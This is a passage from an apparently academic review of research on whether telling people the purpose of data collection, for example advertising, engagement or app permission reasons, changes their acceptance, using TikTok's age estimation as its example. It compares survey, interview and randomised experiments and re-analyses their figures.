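There are reasons to doubt this interpretation. If the messages had alarmed people, they should have made the system seem more threatening, but overall they had no significant effect on perceived threat. The random percentages may have been partly responsible for lowering disclosure, since "8% of our users told us" gives people little encouragement to share. In separate interviews with 17 people, 11 mentioned a low percentage as a reason not to share something, while only five mentioned a high one as a reason to share.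 That looks like ordinary weighing of benefits. But even high percentages didn't raise disclosure above what it was with no message, which a simple weighing of benefits doesn't explain.

The "explanation" message is the most relevant here because it is the only one that gives a purpose without quoting a statistic. The evidence against it is also the weakest. Its negative effects on trust and satisfaction fell just short of significance in the 2012 analysis, and it didn't significantly reduce disclosure of either kind of data. The introduction explained to everyone in the experiment that the service would use their data to recommend apps. Even the group without justifications therefore knew the general purpose, so the experiment can't show what happens when people who don't know the purpose learn it.

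Alarm could matter more when an app collects data without telling its users. Knijnenburg and Kobsa's participants faced 31 requests in a row, so they almost certainly knew that someone wanted their data. Most TikTok users presumably don't know that a model is estimating their age. Explaining the purpose of the estimate would also reveal that it exists, which might alarm users more than the explanation reassures them. An experiment would miss this effect if every group read about the estimate, so it would also need a group that uses the app without being told about it.

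### What each explanation predicts

Telling people that an estimate has a useful purpose does little to distinguish these explanations, because all of them except alarm predict that it will make people more willing. Telling them that the purpose is advertising is a better test. If people accept an estimate for advertising more readily than one with no stated purpose, either they dislike uncertainty or they respond to the form of a reason. Giving them a reason that contains no information can then show which, because it leaves them just as uncertain as before.

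More than one explanation could be true at once. A useful purpose might attract people with its benefit but also alarm them by drawing attention to the collection, and if the two effects were equal, the experiment would show no difference. People who are resigned to data collection may not react to any purpose. The predictions below therefore show what each explanation implies on its own. The empty reason is "we estimate your age because we need an age estimate", and the useful purpose is face filters for someone who likes them. "Higher" and "lower" are relative to acceptance when the company gives no reason.

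| Explanation | No reason | Empty reason | Useful purpose | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less uncertainty | Low, because people don't know the use | No change | Higher | Higher, if people believe it and find it less worrying than not knowing |
| Fit with the setting | Depends on the purpose people assume | No change | Higher, if filters fit the setting better than the purpose people had assumed | No higher, unless people see advertising as part of the setting |
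| Costs and benefits | Low, because people see risks but no benefit | No change | Higher | No higher, unless people value the adverts or the free app they pay for |
| Mere form of a reason | Low | Higher, if agreeing costs little | Higher | Higher, if agreeing costs little |
| Alarm | High, because little draws attention to the collection | Lower | Lower | Lower |

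## Do people accept analysis they believe serves advertising or engagement?

Telling people that an app analyses their faces for advertising won't change their acceptance much if they already assumed it did. The share of people who assume this varies with the company and with how researchers ask the question.

### What people assume

For *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021) surveyed 153 American Google users. Participants spent two minutes on their own My Activity page, which lists the searches, videos and places that Google has recorded for them. They then suggested three purposes for which Google might collect this data. The most common answers were targeted advertising (80% of participants) and personalisation or similar improvements (71%), while 39% thought that Google sold the data.

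The same people then rated Google's own explanations. The share who found the explanation at least slightly appropriate was 67% for web activity, 72% for YouTube and 64% for Maps. The reasons that Farke and colleagues list from Google's help pages are product improvements, recommendations, personalisation and keeping a history, but not advertising, so these ratings don't measure approval of advertising. Most participants approved of the stated purposes while believing that advertising was another, and the researchers didn't ask how appropriate they found that.

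Some of their other answers give indirect evidence. When asked how they benefited from Google's data collection, 16% mentioned personalised adverts, including one person who was glad to be spared the "annoying" ones. Another said that all Google did was "bombard me with more ads". After visiting the page, 40% of participants were less concerned about the data collection than before, and 15% were more concerned. There was no comparison group, so the visit may not have caused the change. Given the totals, though, at least 31 people must have both named advertising as a purpose and become less concerned, so people can believe their data is used for advertising and still be fairly relaxed about it.

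People are less suspicious when an app has an obvious use for the data. *User Comfort with Android Background Resource Accesses in Different Contexts* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2018) reports a vignette experiment with 2,198 Americans. Each participant saw a fictional woman using an invented dating or ride-sharing app, then a diagram of when the app took some of her data and, in most versions, why. Of the participants who received no reason, 76% assumed the app was personalising its service, for example to "find singles that are nearby", and 24% suggested advertising.

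That is far from Google's 80%. Part of the gap must come from the questions, since Farke and colleagues asked for three purposes, which gave advertising three chances to come up. But the cases also differ in how obvious the need for the data is. A dating app plainly needs to know where people are, while it is hard to see why a video app needs the age of someone who hasn't recorded anything. The social media users West and colleagues interviewed also had no obvious purpose to point to, and many of them guessed profit or advertising.

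### Advertising against other purposes

Votipka and colleagues also asked participants how comfortable they would be using the app and how likely to recommend it. The table compares each reason with personalisation that keeps the data on the phone. A figure of 0.34 means the odds of a higher rating were about a third as high as for that kind of personalisation.

| Reason given for taking the data | Comfort | Willingness to recommend |
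|---|---|---|
| Personalisation on the phone | 1 | 1 |
| Personalisation through the app company's server | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| No reason | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Another company's analytics, to improve the app | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Another company's advertising | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Advertising ranked last for both comfort and recommending the app. Its difference from analytics was statistically clear only for recommending the app, so the comfort ratings don't fully support calling advertising the "least acceptable" purpose. People were significantly less comfortable with advertising than with no stated reason, which counts against the ideas that they mainly dislike uncertainty or that they respond simply to being given a reason, whatever it is.

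Uncertainty may still play some part. Most people who received no reason assumed personalisation, yet they were less comfortable than people who read that the app was personalising. Votipka and colleagues suggest that doubt about their own guess bothered them. The difference could also have simpler explanations. A quarter of the people given no reason had thought of advertising, which would lower the comfort ratings. The description of personalisation on the phone also promised that no data would leave the phone. When the data went to the company's server instead, comfort was not significantly higher than with no reason.

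The advertising in this experiment always involved sending data to another company, so some of the dislike may have been of the recipient rather than the purpose. That part of the dislike may not carry over to Instagram and TikTok, which sell advertising themselves.

Comfort also depended on when the app took data and what kind it took. It fell just as much when the app took data whenever it changed, even with the app off the screen, instead of right after Jane pressed a relevant button (0.34 again). It fell much further when the app read text messages instead of location (0.12). A majority were comfortable only when the app took data right after the button press. Someone who objects to an app using their data for advertising may therefore object nearly as much to a purpose they like better if the app takes the data without their knowledge.

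Participants rated an imaginary woman's app and had nothing to lose themselves. Votipka and colleagues therefore rely only on comparisons between groups. The order of the reasons for collecting data, ranked by comfort, is more trustworthy than the level of comfort with any one of them.

### What people hear in the labels

An app that states its purpose honestly may still leave users with the wrong idea. Kyi, Mhaidli and colleagues (2024), in *It doesn't tell me anything about how my data is used*, interviewed 23 people in the UK and Ireland about six purposes that often appear in cookie notices, the pop-ups in which websites ask permission to track visitors:

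- Strictly Necessary
- Performance and Functionality
- Statistics and Analytics
- Advertising
- Personalized Advertising
- Personalized Content

Participants first said what they thought each name meant and whether they would share data for it. They then read several real descriptions of each purpose.

All participants understood "Personalized Advertising", but they always confused it with plain "Advertising", which is supposed to mean showing everybody the same adverts. This is a reasonable mistake, because if a website asks for your data in order to advertise to you, you would expect the data to affect which adverts you see. A survey that asks about "advertising" will therefore mostly collect opinions about the personalised kind.

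Many participants also believed that websites covertly used every purpose for advertising in some way, including purposes officially unrelated to it. One said they "would like to call" Statistics and Analytics advertising. The suspicion had some basis, because two of the descriptions of Statistics and Analytics that participants read mentioned advertising, and Kyi and colleagues cite earlier research that found supposedly essential cookies being used for advertising.

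Most participants were unhappy to share data for either advertising purpose and more comfortable with the necessary, performance and analytics purposes. Some thought "Personalized Content" was another name for personalised adverts. Once participants learned what it was and that it wasn't advertising, most said they were comfortable with it because it seemed convenient. Their belief about its purpose had changed while the label stayed the same. This is only an interview finding, without counts or a comparison group, but it comes closer than most to showing that perceived purpose affects acceptance.

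The suspicion creates a problem for companies with innocent purposes. Suppose the camera app estimates ages only to fit face filters, and the company says so. A user who thinks every stated purpose is a cover for advertising will react as if the company had said the purpose was advertising. None of the 23 participants felt well informed about what happens to data online, and the descriptions they read gave them little reason to trust the companies more.

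Being open about using people's data for advertising may make them feel less vulnerable, but many don't notice the disclosure. *Online Behavioral Advertising* (Boerman, Kruikemeier and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2017) reviews 32 studies of adverts based on people's online behaviour. In one, by Aguirre and colleagues, highly personalised adverts made people feel more vulnerable only if the company hadn't openly said that it used their data. In another, only a quarter of people remembered seeing the icon that advertisers use to disclose this kind of targeting.

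### Two arguments for the same adverts

Companies that admit to using data for advertising usually defend it by saying that targeting makes adverts more relevant to the user. They can instead argue that adverts pay for a free service, so users owe the website something in return. *Targeted Online Advertising* (Schumann, von Wangenheim and Groene, 2014) compared these arguments in one survey experiment and two field experiments in Germany.

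In the survey experiment, 408 people imagined visiting a real news website and read a message about its adverts. They then rated their willingness to let the site use their browsing to target adverts. A message saying that adverts kept the news free raised willingness by about half a point on a seven-point scale, compared with a neutral message. A message saying that they would see adverts that interested them made almost no difference (0.02 of a point).

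The neutral version of the relevance message said that the site wanted to help advertisers reach their target group. People accepted targeting just as readily with this version as with the version that presented it as a service to them. The latter even made the site's procedures seem less fair. Participants apparently didn't believe it, since it didn't raise their expectations of seeing relevant adverts.

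In the field experiments, real visitors to free websites saw a small pop-up with a request to answer questions about their interests and media habits. The advertising network would use the answers for targeting. Roughly half the visitors saw the relevance argument, and half saw the argument about paying for a free service.

| Websites | Argument | Visitors | Clicked | Finished the questions, of those who clicked |
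|---|---|---|---|---|
| News site, 2010 | Relevance | 19,566 | 0.88% | 19.76% |
| News site, 2010 | Free service | 19,721 | 2.10% | 39.61% |
| Question-and-answer site, 2010 | Relevance | 40,114 | 0.46% | 4.35% |
| Question-and-answer site, 2010 | Free service | 39,900 | 0.83% | 16.57% |
| 31 sites, 2012 | Relevance | 2,610,672 | 0.39% | 19.49% |
| 31 sites, 2012 | Free service | 2,507,069 | 0.55% | 22.00% |

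The free-service argument had the better result in every comparison in the table. Judging by the rates in the 2010 experiment, about 219 people finished the questions after reading it, compared with about 42 after reading the relevance argument. *Let consumers accept cookies* (Ouwehand, 2018), a student thesis with 331 respondents, also found that appeals to reciprocity could make people more accepting of behavioural advertising.

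But almost nobody did what either message asked. In the larger experiment, about 12 in every 10,000 visitors finished the questions after the free-service argument and about eight after the other. These figures don't show that over 99% of visitors rejected targeted adverts, because volunteering for a five-minute questionnaire takes effort and putting up with tracking doesn't. The messages also differed in more than their argument. The more successful one in 2010 began "Your support is required!", a plea for help that might have worked for some other cause too.

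Both messages gave targeted advertising as the purpose, but they offered different reasons to go along with it. The results therefore suggest that people can be more willing to serve a purpose they don't much care for if they think the exchange is fair, and that promising them a benefit they don't believe in doesn't make them more willing.

The argument may not work well for TikTok or Instagram, where users make nearly all the videos. Schumann and colleagues found that it drew fewer clicks on sites with more user-made content, presumably because visitors felt they owed the company less. The relevance argument did better on four of the 31 sites, which had more user-made content and lower quality ratings.

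### Tolerance, trade and resignation

Many people who dislike targeted advertising use services that depend on it. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper), based on a 2015 telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users, argues that most people are resigned to giving up their data. Marketers tend to describe this as a trade in which people give up data because they think they are getting something worth having.

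Respondents first judged whether particular trades were fair, and 91% disagreed that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowing. For free Wi-Fi, 71% disagreed that it makes it fair for a shop to monitor what they do online there. A smaller majority, 55%, objected to a shop building a picture of them to improve its service. Only 4% agreed with all three trades, and 21% were favourable when their three answers were averaged.

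The interviewers also described a more concrete offer, in which the participant's usual supermarket would give discounts in exchange for recording all their grocery purchases. 43% said yes, about twice as many as favoured trades in general. To explain the difference, Turow and colleagues counted people as resigned if they wanted control over what marketers learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. 58% of the whole sample was resigned. Among those who accepted the supermarket's offer, 57% were resigned and only 32% favoured trades in general.

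The 57% in the last comparison isn't strong evidence for resignation, because 58% of everyone is resigned and a group picked at random would show about the same figure. The percentages imply that about 42% of resigned people took the offer, compared with about 44% of everyone else. About 66% of people favourable to trades took it, compared with 37% of the rest. The report gives a correlation of 0.56 between approving of trades and accepting the supermarket's discounts, and of -0.01 between resignation and accepting them, so knowing whether people in this survey approved of trades helped a lot in predicting who would hand over their data, while knowing whether they were resigned didn't help.

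Turow and colleagues also point out that acceptance dropped when the interviewer mentioned what the supermarket would work out from the purchases. It fell from 43% to 33% if the supermarket would infer whether people bought low-fat food, to 27% for whether they had children and how old, and to 19% for their race or ethnicity. They take this as evidence that people aren't weighing costs and benefits. It seems more like evidence that they are. The discount stayed the same, the cost went up, and fewer people wanted the deal. (It also fits the distinction between collecting data and analysing it, since many people who would let a shop record their purchases balked at what it might conclude from them.)

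A reasonable reply to the resignation argument is that many people knowingly trade data for things they want. One Google user in the study by Farke and colleagues disliked the loss of privacy but enjoyed the convenience and felt it was "worth it". In the 2015 survey, people who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to accept the supermarket's offer, which counts against the view that only uninformed people would accept.

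A later survey gives resignation more support. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, surveyed 2,014 American adults in 2022 with unconditional funding from Facebook. They classed 74% as resigned. The supermarket's offer was accepted by 47%, and of those who accepted, 81% were resigned and 50% believed in trades. These percentages imply that about half of resigned people took the offer, compared with only about a third of the others.

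It still doesn't follow that people accepted because they were resigned. The 81% and the 50% must overlap, so at least three in ten of those who took the offer were resigned and also believed in trades. Someone can regret having so little control over their data and still think that money off their shopping is a good deal. Resignation should also matter less at a supermarket, where anyone can turn the offer down and pay full price, than where refusing seems impossible or pointless. Most of Kyi and colleagues' interviewees thought that organisations would find a way to collect their data even if they declined. In a survey by eco, a German internet industry association, 55% of people said one reason they didn't read privacy policies in full was that they would have to agree anyway to use the service.

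The rise in resignation from 58% to 74% should be interpreted cautiously because the two surveys differed. The first asked whether people had come to "accept" that they had little control, while the second asked whether they had come to "believe" it, which is easier to agree with for someone who is still annoyed about it. Everyone also answered the first survey by telephone, while most people answered the second online.

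The weak point in the reply is the word "knowingly". In the 2022 survey, 77% of people correctly answered no more than nine of 17 true-or-false questions about data and the internet. A third thought that a website with a privacy policy wouldn't share their information without permission. Some people also overestimated what companies do, with 44% believing that some social media platforms listen to conversations through people's phones to sell them adverts, which Turow and colleagues mark as false. Many people clearly have some idea that they exchange their data for services, but not much idea of what they give up.

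Some people may have stopped thinking about data sharing, rather than accepting it as a trade or resigning themselves to it. *Dutch consumers feel powerless over their own data*, a survey published by the Dutch company Conclusion, reports that 53% found sharing data so normal that they hardly thought about it any more. In the same survey, 68% did not consider it logical for a service to be free in exchange for personal information, so many people reject the argument that worked best for Schumann and colleagues. Younger people may be more open to such exchanges. In a British survey of 2,000 consumers reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2025), 41% of Generation Z, still a minority, were willing to share data for faster, more personalised or smoother online experiences, against 29% of baby boomers. The company behind that survey sells privacy technology.

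People keep using advertising-funded apps for different reasons. Some think trading their data for the service is fair, and others would refuse if they thought it would help. A large group appears to hold both views, or neither very firmly. Continued use is therefore poor evidence of approval, though not everyone who stays is resigned.

None of these accounts fits the camera app very well if its users don't know about the age estimate, because people can't agree to trade information they don't know they are giving. The closest survey question is about companies collecting information without people's knowledge in exchange for a discount, which 91% rejected in 2015 and 88% in 2022. That question combines the trade with secrecy, but people objected much less to the other trades, which suggests that secrecy explains a good part of the rejection.

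### Engagement

A company may also analyse people to keep them on its app for longer. Suppose the camera app used its age estimate to choose videos that would hold the user's attention. This is related to advertising, because someone who watches for longer sees more adverts, but the worry here is about the company trying to take up her time rather than sell her something.

There is little evidence about how people react to analysis they believe serves engagement. P20, the interviewee who was angry with TikTok, guessed at both engagement and advertising, so his anger can't be attributed to either one. A Google user complained that the My Activity page didn't show whether Google recorded "what I engage with, how long I'm there". Neither Votipka and colleagues' reasons nor Kyi and colleagues' six purposes included engagement.

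The closest evidence on engagement concerns personalised content, which people seem to like much better than advertising. Most of Kyi and colleagues' participants were comfortable with it once they understood it, and Google's users rated the explanation for YouTube, which promises better recommendations, as the most appropriate. These findings concern a benefit to the user rather than the company's interest in engagement, though companies could cite them as approval of both because the same software may serve both aims. A user might be happy for an app to find videos she will enjoy but much less happy for it to find ones she can't stop watching.

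A vignette experiment could fairly easily measure how much less people accept analysis when they believe it serves engagement. All participants would read about an app that makes the same age estimate and recommends the same videos. Half would read that the purpose was to show people videos they would like, and half that it was to keep them watching for longer. If the second group were much less accepting, ratings of personalised content would be a bad guide to what people think of analysis that serves engagement.

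## Do more people allow access when an app states its reason?

Apps generally have to ask before using a phone's camera or location, and some say why. Researchers can therefore count how often people allow access, instead of relying on how comfortable people say they are. In a study of 1,719 people using their own phones, users refused requests that came with an explanation about half as often as those that didn't, but in a randomised experiment with 2,579 people, explanations made no detectable difference.

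The result from people's own phones looks more favorable to companies that explain why they want access, but it leaves out many of the refusals. The experiments also have problems, and their results don't all agree.

### How an app asks

Each app runs in a closed-off part of the phone and can't reach the camera, microphone, contacts or location until the user gives it permission. On older versions of Android, people had to grant every permission an app requested when they installed it, or go without the app. Since October 2015, Android apps have been able to ask while they are running, as iPhone apps already did. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes requests made as soon as the app opens from requests made "in context", when the user does something that needs the data.

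The operating system supplies the request and its buttons, and the developer writes the reason, if there is one. iPhones show the reason inside the request. Android developers can show it on their own screen, before the system's request or after the user refuses.

Elbitar and colleagues found reasons for only 16% of 2,569 permission requests in popular Android apps, and in about half of those cases the developer wrote only that the app needed the permission. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android*, cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on making these explanations clearer, notes that developers can write what they like and that the phone's system has no mechanism to enforce the official guidelines.

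A permission also covers access to data regardless of how the app uses it, so a video app that already has camera access can use the camera to estimate someone's age without another prompt.

### Two early experiments

In their 2012 comparison of the blackjack game and the map app, Lin and colleagues found that telling people why an app collected their data eased their worries somewhat. They measured how people felt but didn't test whether more of them allowed access.

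In *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) showed 772 smartphone users requests for six kinds of data, soon after iPhone apps gained the ability to give reasons. People granted more requests when a reason was included. What the reason said didn't seem to matter, just as an empty excuse worked at the photocopier. People are 12% more likely to grant a request that has a reason, according to a figure cited in *SCOPE*.

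Shih, Liccardi and Weitzner (2015), in *Privacy Tipping Points in Smartphones Privacy Preferences*, found that some stated reasons made people less willing to disclose data than no reason at all. For four weeks, 34 people answered questions on their own phones, up to 14 times a day, about whether they would disclose their location or activity to an app for a particular purpose. The table gives their average willingness on a scale from one (definitely not) to five (definitely).

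| Purpose in the question | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| To improve the app for the user | 3.37 |
| To test new features | 3.34 |
| None given | 3.06 |
| "so that the app has your information" | 2.74 |
| To profile the user for market research | 2.66 |
| To show the user personalised adverts | 2.61 |
| To sell the information | 1.97 |

People were more likely to allow access when the app gave no purpose than when it gave any of four of the six purposes, including the one that conveyed no information. Shih and colleagues suggest that a vague purpose alerted people to the possibility of uses they wouldn't like. One participant said that if an app was just collecting data to store it, "I wouldn't know what it is doing with the data". People also don't know this when an app gives no purpose, but then nothing prompts them to think about it.

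The two teams may have got different results because they asked in different ways. As Shih and colleagues point out, Tan and colleagues' participants answered a one-off survey about screenshots of apps they might never have used. Shih and colleagues' participants were thinking about a place they had just been and, in most of the questions, an app on their phone. That is an advantage, but participants didn't actually share data with the apps in either study, and Shih and colleagues' questions made purpose unusually hard to ignore. Some sets of questions named one app and then listed all seven versions of the purpose in a row. Giving no purpose looks much more attractive next to an offer to sell your information than it does alone. The researchers also removed ten people who couldn't explain why their answers were inconsistent, which probably left a group with firmer rules about sharing than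 most people have.

So the table is better read as evidence that people can tell good purposes from bad ones when they have to compare the two, not as a forecast of what they would tap.

### What people did on their own phones

Cao and colleagues studied people's real decisions rather than asking hypothetical questions. They paid people in ten countries and regions $10 each to keep a monitoring app on their Android phones for 30 days. The app recorded 36,152 permission decisions and followed nearly a third of them with a short survey. It also looked for explanations on the screen just before each request.

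People refused 15.4% of the requests that came without an explanation and 7.1% of those that came with one. An explanation still roughly halved the odds of a refusal after the researchers adjusted for the type of data, the user's country, age, gender, education and attitudes to privacy, and whether the user had expected the request. This estimate also accounts for differences in refusal rates between apps and between people.

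People also refused more of the requests they said they hadn't expected (26.9%) than of those they said they had (12.2%). They reported this just after deciding, however, and someone who has just refused a request may be more inclined to call it unexpected. Their predictions when they installed the app give a safer comparison, because they had nothing to refuse yet. They later refused 14.2% of the requests they hadn't predicted and 10.2% of those they had, a much smaller gap. Expecting a request also doesn't mean believing that the app was entitled to the data.

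Apps that explain their requests may differ in other ways from apps that don't, which is one reason to doubt that the explanation itself halves the chance of a refusal. A developer who writes an explanation may also ask at a sensible moment, or only for data that the app obviously needs. Statistical adjustment can remove some of these differences, but Cao and colleagues had little data on any particular app, with at most 54 explained requests for a single one.

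The more serious problem is that many refusals were never counted. Suppose an app first shows its own screen asking for your location to find nearby shops, with the buttons "Yes" and "Not now". If you tap "Not now", the app may never send the official request, so the monitoring app has no refusal to record. An app that gives no explanation has no such screen, so the monitoring app records every refusal.

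Cao and colleagues found 540 refusals of this kind but left them out of their rates because the behaviour affected only 15% of the apps. Those 15% are the apps that give explanations, so all 540 were refusals of explained requests. Their rates cover 1,804 explained requests, of which people refused about 128. Adding the 540 gives 668 refusals out of 2,344, or about 28%, which is nearly twice the rate for unexplained requests.

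This isn't a reliable estimate either. Some of the 540 came from web pages in a browser, and a person who taps "Not now" today may agree next week. But the researchers checked only messages in English, so they will have missed some. The raw figures are therefore too uncertain to establish even whether explained requests had more or fewer refusals.

The study also shows that people often grant access without feeling comfortable about it. In the surveys that followed, people said they would have preferred to grant access only temporarily in 24% of cases. They felt comfortable with 36% of those grants and 53% of the others, or about half of all grants. They were neutral or uncomfortable about the rest. The most common reason for allowing access, given for 37% of grants, was that they wanted to use a feature that needed the permission.

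### Randomised tests

In an experiment, researchers can choose at random which requests come with a reason, so differences between apps don't bias the comparison, and they can count every refusal. Elbitar and colleagues did this with imitations of 30 real apps. Each of 473 people in the United States tried four of the apps, with a task in each, such as setting up a conference call. For each person, two apps gave a reason on a separate screen before the request, and two gave none. Half of the requests came as soon as the app opened, and half came in context. Every reason gave a specific use for the data.

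Stating a reason had a large effect on whether people granted access. For requests that appeared as soon as the app opened, the researchers' model implies that the share granting access rose from about 74% without a reason to 89% with one. For requests made in context, it rose from about 81% to 92%. Reasons also gave people a clearer idea of the request's purpose and made them feel better informed.

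Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, got a very different result. The two researchers, who work at Google, showed 2,579 American Android users a location request from each of three imaginary apps, for wallpaper, local news and ride sharing. Each request had one of the following:

- no reason
- a "high quality" reason, such as finding nearby drivers
- an uninformative reason, "Your location is needed for app functionality"
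- a version of the high-quality reason that also mentioned advertising

The table shows how many people refused.

| App | No reason | High-quality reason | Uninformative reason | Reason mentioning advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper | 40.9% | 43.8% | 43.9% | 42.1% |
| Local news | 15.5% | 17.2% | 19.5% | 15.6% |
| Ride sharing | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

In every row, people refused least often when the app gave no reason, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to rule out more than a small benefit from giving a reason. For the wallpaper and news apps, the high-quality reason is unlikely to have cut refusals by more than about two percentage points.

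The type of app mattered far more than any reason it stated. Overall, 57% of people let the wallpaper app have their location, compared with 83% for the news app and 98% for the ride-sharing app. Of those who allowed access, 91% gave the ride-sharing app their exact position rather than their general area, but only 29% did so for the news app. These choices were sensible, since a driver has to find the right street corner, while a local news service only needs to know the town.

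The reasons may have had no effect because most people didn't read them. After the last request, only 32% of people could pick out the reason they had just seen, or correctly say that there hadn't been one. Berke and Johnson repeated their analysis with just these 829 people and again found no effect. But this check is weak evidence because it covers only the ride-sharing app, and just 20 of the 829 refused access, so even a very persuasive reason couldn't have reduced refusals by much.

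The wallpaper results also have a weakness. The supposedly high-quality reason was that the location would help the company "improve our service", which could mean almost anything, so the app that people refused most often never gave them a convincing reason to agree. The most informative result in the table is that the news app gave a specific reason (local news, weather and traffic) and this did not reduce refusals.

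Smith and Jain (2027), in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason*, appear to report the same experiment, with the same number of participants and the same result, so their paper isn't a second confirmation. They add that reasons could improve people's opinion of Android, as long as the reasons didn't mention using data for adverts. At least some participants must therefore have taken in the reasons, even though this didn't change what they allowed. Smith and Jain also surveyed 323 Android developers, many of whom expected that requiring reasons would lead more users to grant access.

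### Better explanations

Most apps that give a reason give a poor one, so a better explanation might persuade more people to allow access. In March 2018, 307 people in the EU considered a request from shop.io, an invented app that would track their visits to shops and recommend offers. One group read a vague reason that sounded like marketing. Another read a short notice with the information that EU law requires, including the purpose, how long the company would keep the data and the right to withdraw consent. A third group got the same information through a series of illustrated screens.

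People who saw the fuller explanations understood the app better. On a test scored from -10 to 10, the average was about zero for the vague reason, 1.4 for the notice and 3.8 for the illustrated screens. But the share who let the app track their location hardly changed, at 57%, 58% and 53%. With only about 100 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points. The explanations may also have reassured some people and put off others in roughly equal numbers.

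Two of the researchers who had tested the imitation apps later studied which parts of an explanation mattered. For *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) wrote 320 messages from phrases that real apps use and showed four to each of 960 people. Some messages named a feature that needed the data, such as scanning documents, while others said only that the app needed the permission to work correctly. Some also included a promise, a reminder or a pointer to the privacy policy.

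The results are in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For the plainest message, the odds that a typical person would allow access were 1.76, which is a probability of about 64% (1.76 divided by 2.76). Naming a specific feature multiplied the odds by 1.12, raising them to 1.97, or about 66%. The other figures come from the same calculation.

| Change to the plainest message | Odds multiplied by | Share allowing access |
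|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 64% |
| Names the feature that needs the data | 1.12 | 66% |
| Promises that no personal data will leave the phone | 1.43 | 72% |
| Says that users can change their minds at any time | 1.28 | 69% |
| Mentions the privacy policy | 1.07 | 65% |
| Says "we would like" the permission | 0.71 | 56% |

The promise, the reminder and the polite phrase had statistically significant effects. Naming a feature did not, even though the researchers had told people to read each message carefully, so the two extra percentage points may be due to chance. Every group was given a reason, so the experiment shows that a specific reason did little better than a vague one, but it doesn't test whether giving a reason is better than giving none.

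People felt better informed when the message named a feature, but also when it only mentioned that a privacy policy existed, which told them nothing about the app. People can evidently feel informed without being given information, which is a reason for caution about studies that ask them whether they understand why an app wants their data.

The most effective addition was a promise about what would not happen to the data, even though people had no proof that the promise was true.

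### Purposes outside app permissions

Stating a purpose has been no more effective in other settings. *Situational user consent for access to personal Information* reports a 2020 online experiment in which an unknown organisation asked for access to people's Facebook profiles. It gave its purpose as security, business or academic research, and about the same share of people agreed in each case. How much the organisation paid and how willing people were to disclose information in general helped to explain their decisions. People may have had little reason to believe a purpose stated by an organisation they had never heard of.

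Henninger, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Attitudes toward Mouse-Tracking Paradata Collection*, asked 1,498 people in Germany about an imaginary university survey that would record their mouse movements. Such recordings can reveal answers a person considered and then changed, and even hint at their emotional state. The researchers expected people to be more willing to be tracked if they were told the purpose. When the request for mouse tracking was separate from the survey invitation, the versions that gave a reason (scientific research, understanding the answers or improving the survey), taken together, got less agreement than the version that gave none. When a single request covered both, giving a reason made no detectable difference.

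Requiring people to accept mouse tracking in order to take the survey increased the share willing to be tracked more than explaining the tracking did. When tracking was compulsory, about 75% were willing to take part. When it was optional, 86% were willing to do the survey, but only 62% were willing to do both.

The drop in willingness fits the idea that a stated reason can warn people, but the evidence is modest. The drop only just reached statistical significance, in one of several comparisons, and nobody was actually recording anything.

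### Why the results conflict

Once the missing refusals are taken into account, the figures from people's own phones no longer clearly contradict the experiments in which reasons had no effect. However, two randomised tests still conflict. Elbitar and colleagues found in 2021 that reasons greatly increased the share of people granting access, and Berke and Johnson found that they didn't.

Attention is probably part of the explanation. In the 2021 experiment, each reason appeared on its own screen, which people had to get past before they reached the request. After each app that gave a reason, the researchers asked people to recall the reason and who had written it. After the first time, people would have known to look out for the next reason and would have noticed when there wasn't one. Even so, only 49% of the answers about the content of the reason were correct, and 37% of people thought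 the phone's operating system had written it. Berke and Johnson put their reasons inside the request and asked about them only once, at the end of a survey that typically took a little over two minutes.

<br>

That is closer to how people use their phones, so the later experiment is the better guide to what a line of text in a permission request would achieve. The earlier one may better show what happens when people consider the reason. But inattention can't be the only explanation, because people who carefully read the messages in *The Power of Words* were barely swayed by specific reasons either.

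The choice of apps probably matters too, because people often know why an app requests their data before it gives a reason. A ride-sharing app, for example, has little need to explain why it requests their location. According to *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), earlier research found that users decide mainly by how a permission relates to the app's function and their expectations. The 2021 experiment included apps that requested data for less obvious features, and it measured how clear the purpose seemed to people before they used the app. Each extra point of clarity, on a seven-point scale, roughly doubled the odds that they would grant access.

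This suggests that perceived purpose may matter a great deal even when stated purpose doesn't. If people can guess the purpose from the type of app, they learn nothing new from the stated reason. The large differences between Berke and Johnson's three apps fit this account but don't prove it, because the apps also differed in how much users would benefit from sharing their location. People may share their location with a ride-sharing app simply because they want a ride.

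A reason should help most when a request looks odd but has a good explanation. Suppose a wallpaper app wanted people's location so that it could switch to a night scene at sunset. Few people would guess this, and those who learned it might well change their minds. Berke and Johnson didn't test a request of this kind. Their odd request had no good explanation, and the requests they could explain well were already fairly easy to understand. An age estimate in a video app is more like the wallpaper app's request, since users are unlikely to work out that it might protect children.

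Nearly all of the experiments also asked people to imagine the decision. This can't explain why their results differ, but it does limit how well the results apply to real phones, where people have chosen the app and want to get on with using it. An app company could test the effect on real users quite easily by showing its reason to a random half of new users. It would have to count everyone who tapped "Not now" on the explanation as having refused.

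## Can a good purpose make up for not being asked?

Unlike the apps in the permission experiments, TikTok ran its model without asking, which bothered some of West and colleagues' interviewees even though they felt they understood why TikTok ran it. To find out whether a better purpose would have satisfied them, researchers need to vary purpose and permission separately. If all the good purposes in a survey and none of the bad ones come with permission, researchers can't tell whether people are reacting to the purpose or the permission.

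There is good evidence that people would rather have data used for a good purpose without permission than for a bad purpose with permission. But they may not find the good use acceptable, and even those who do may think somebody should have asked.

### Research without consent, marketing with it

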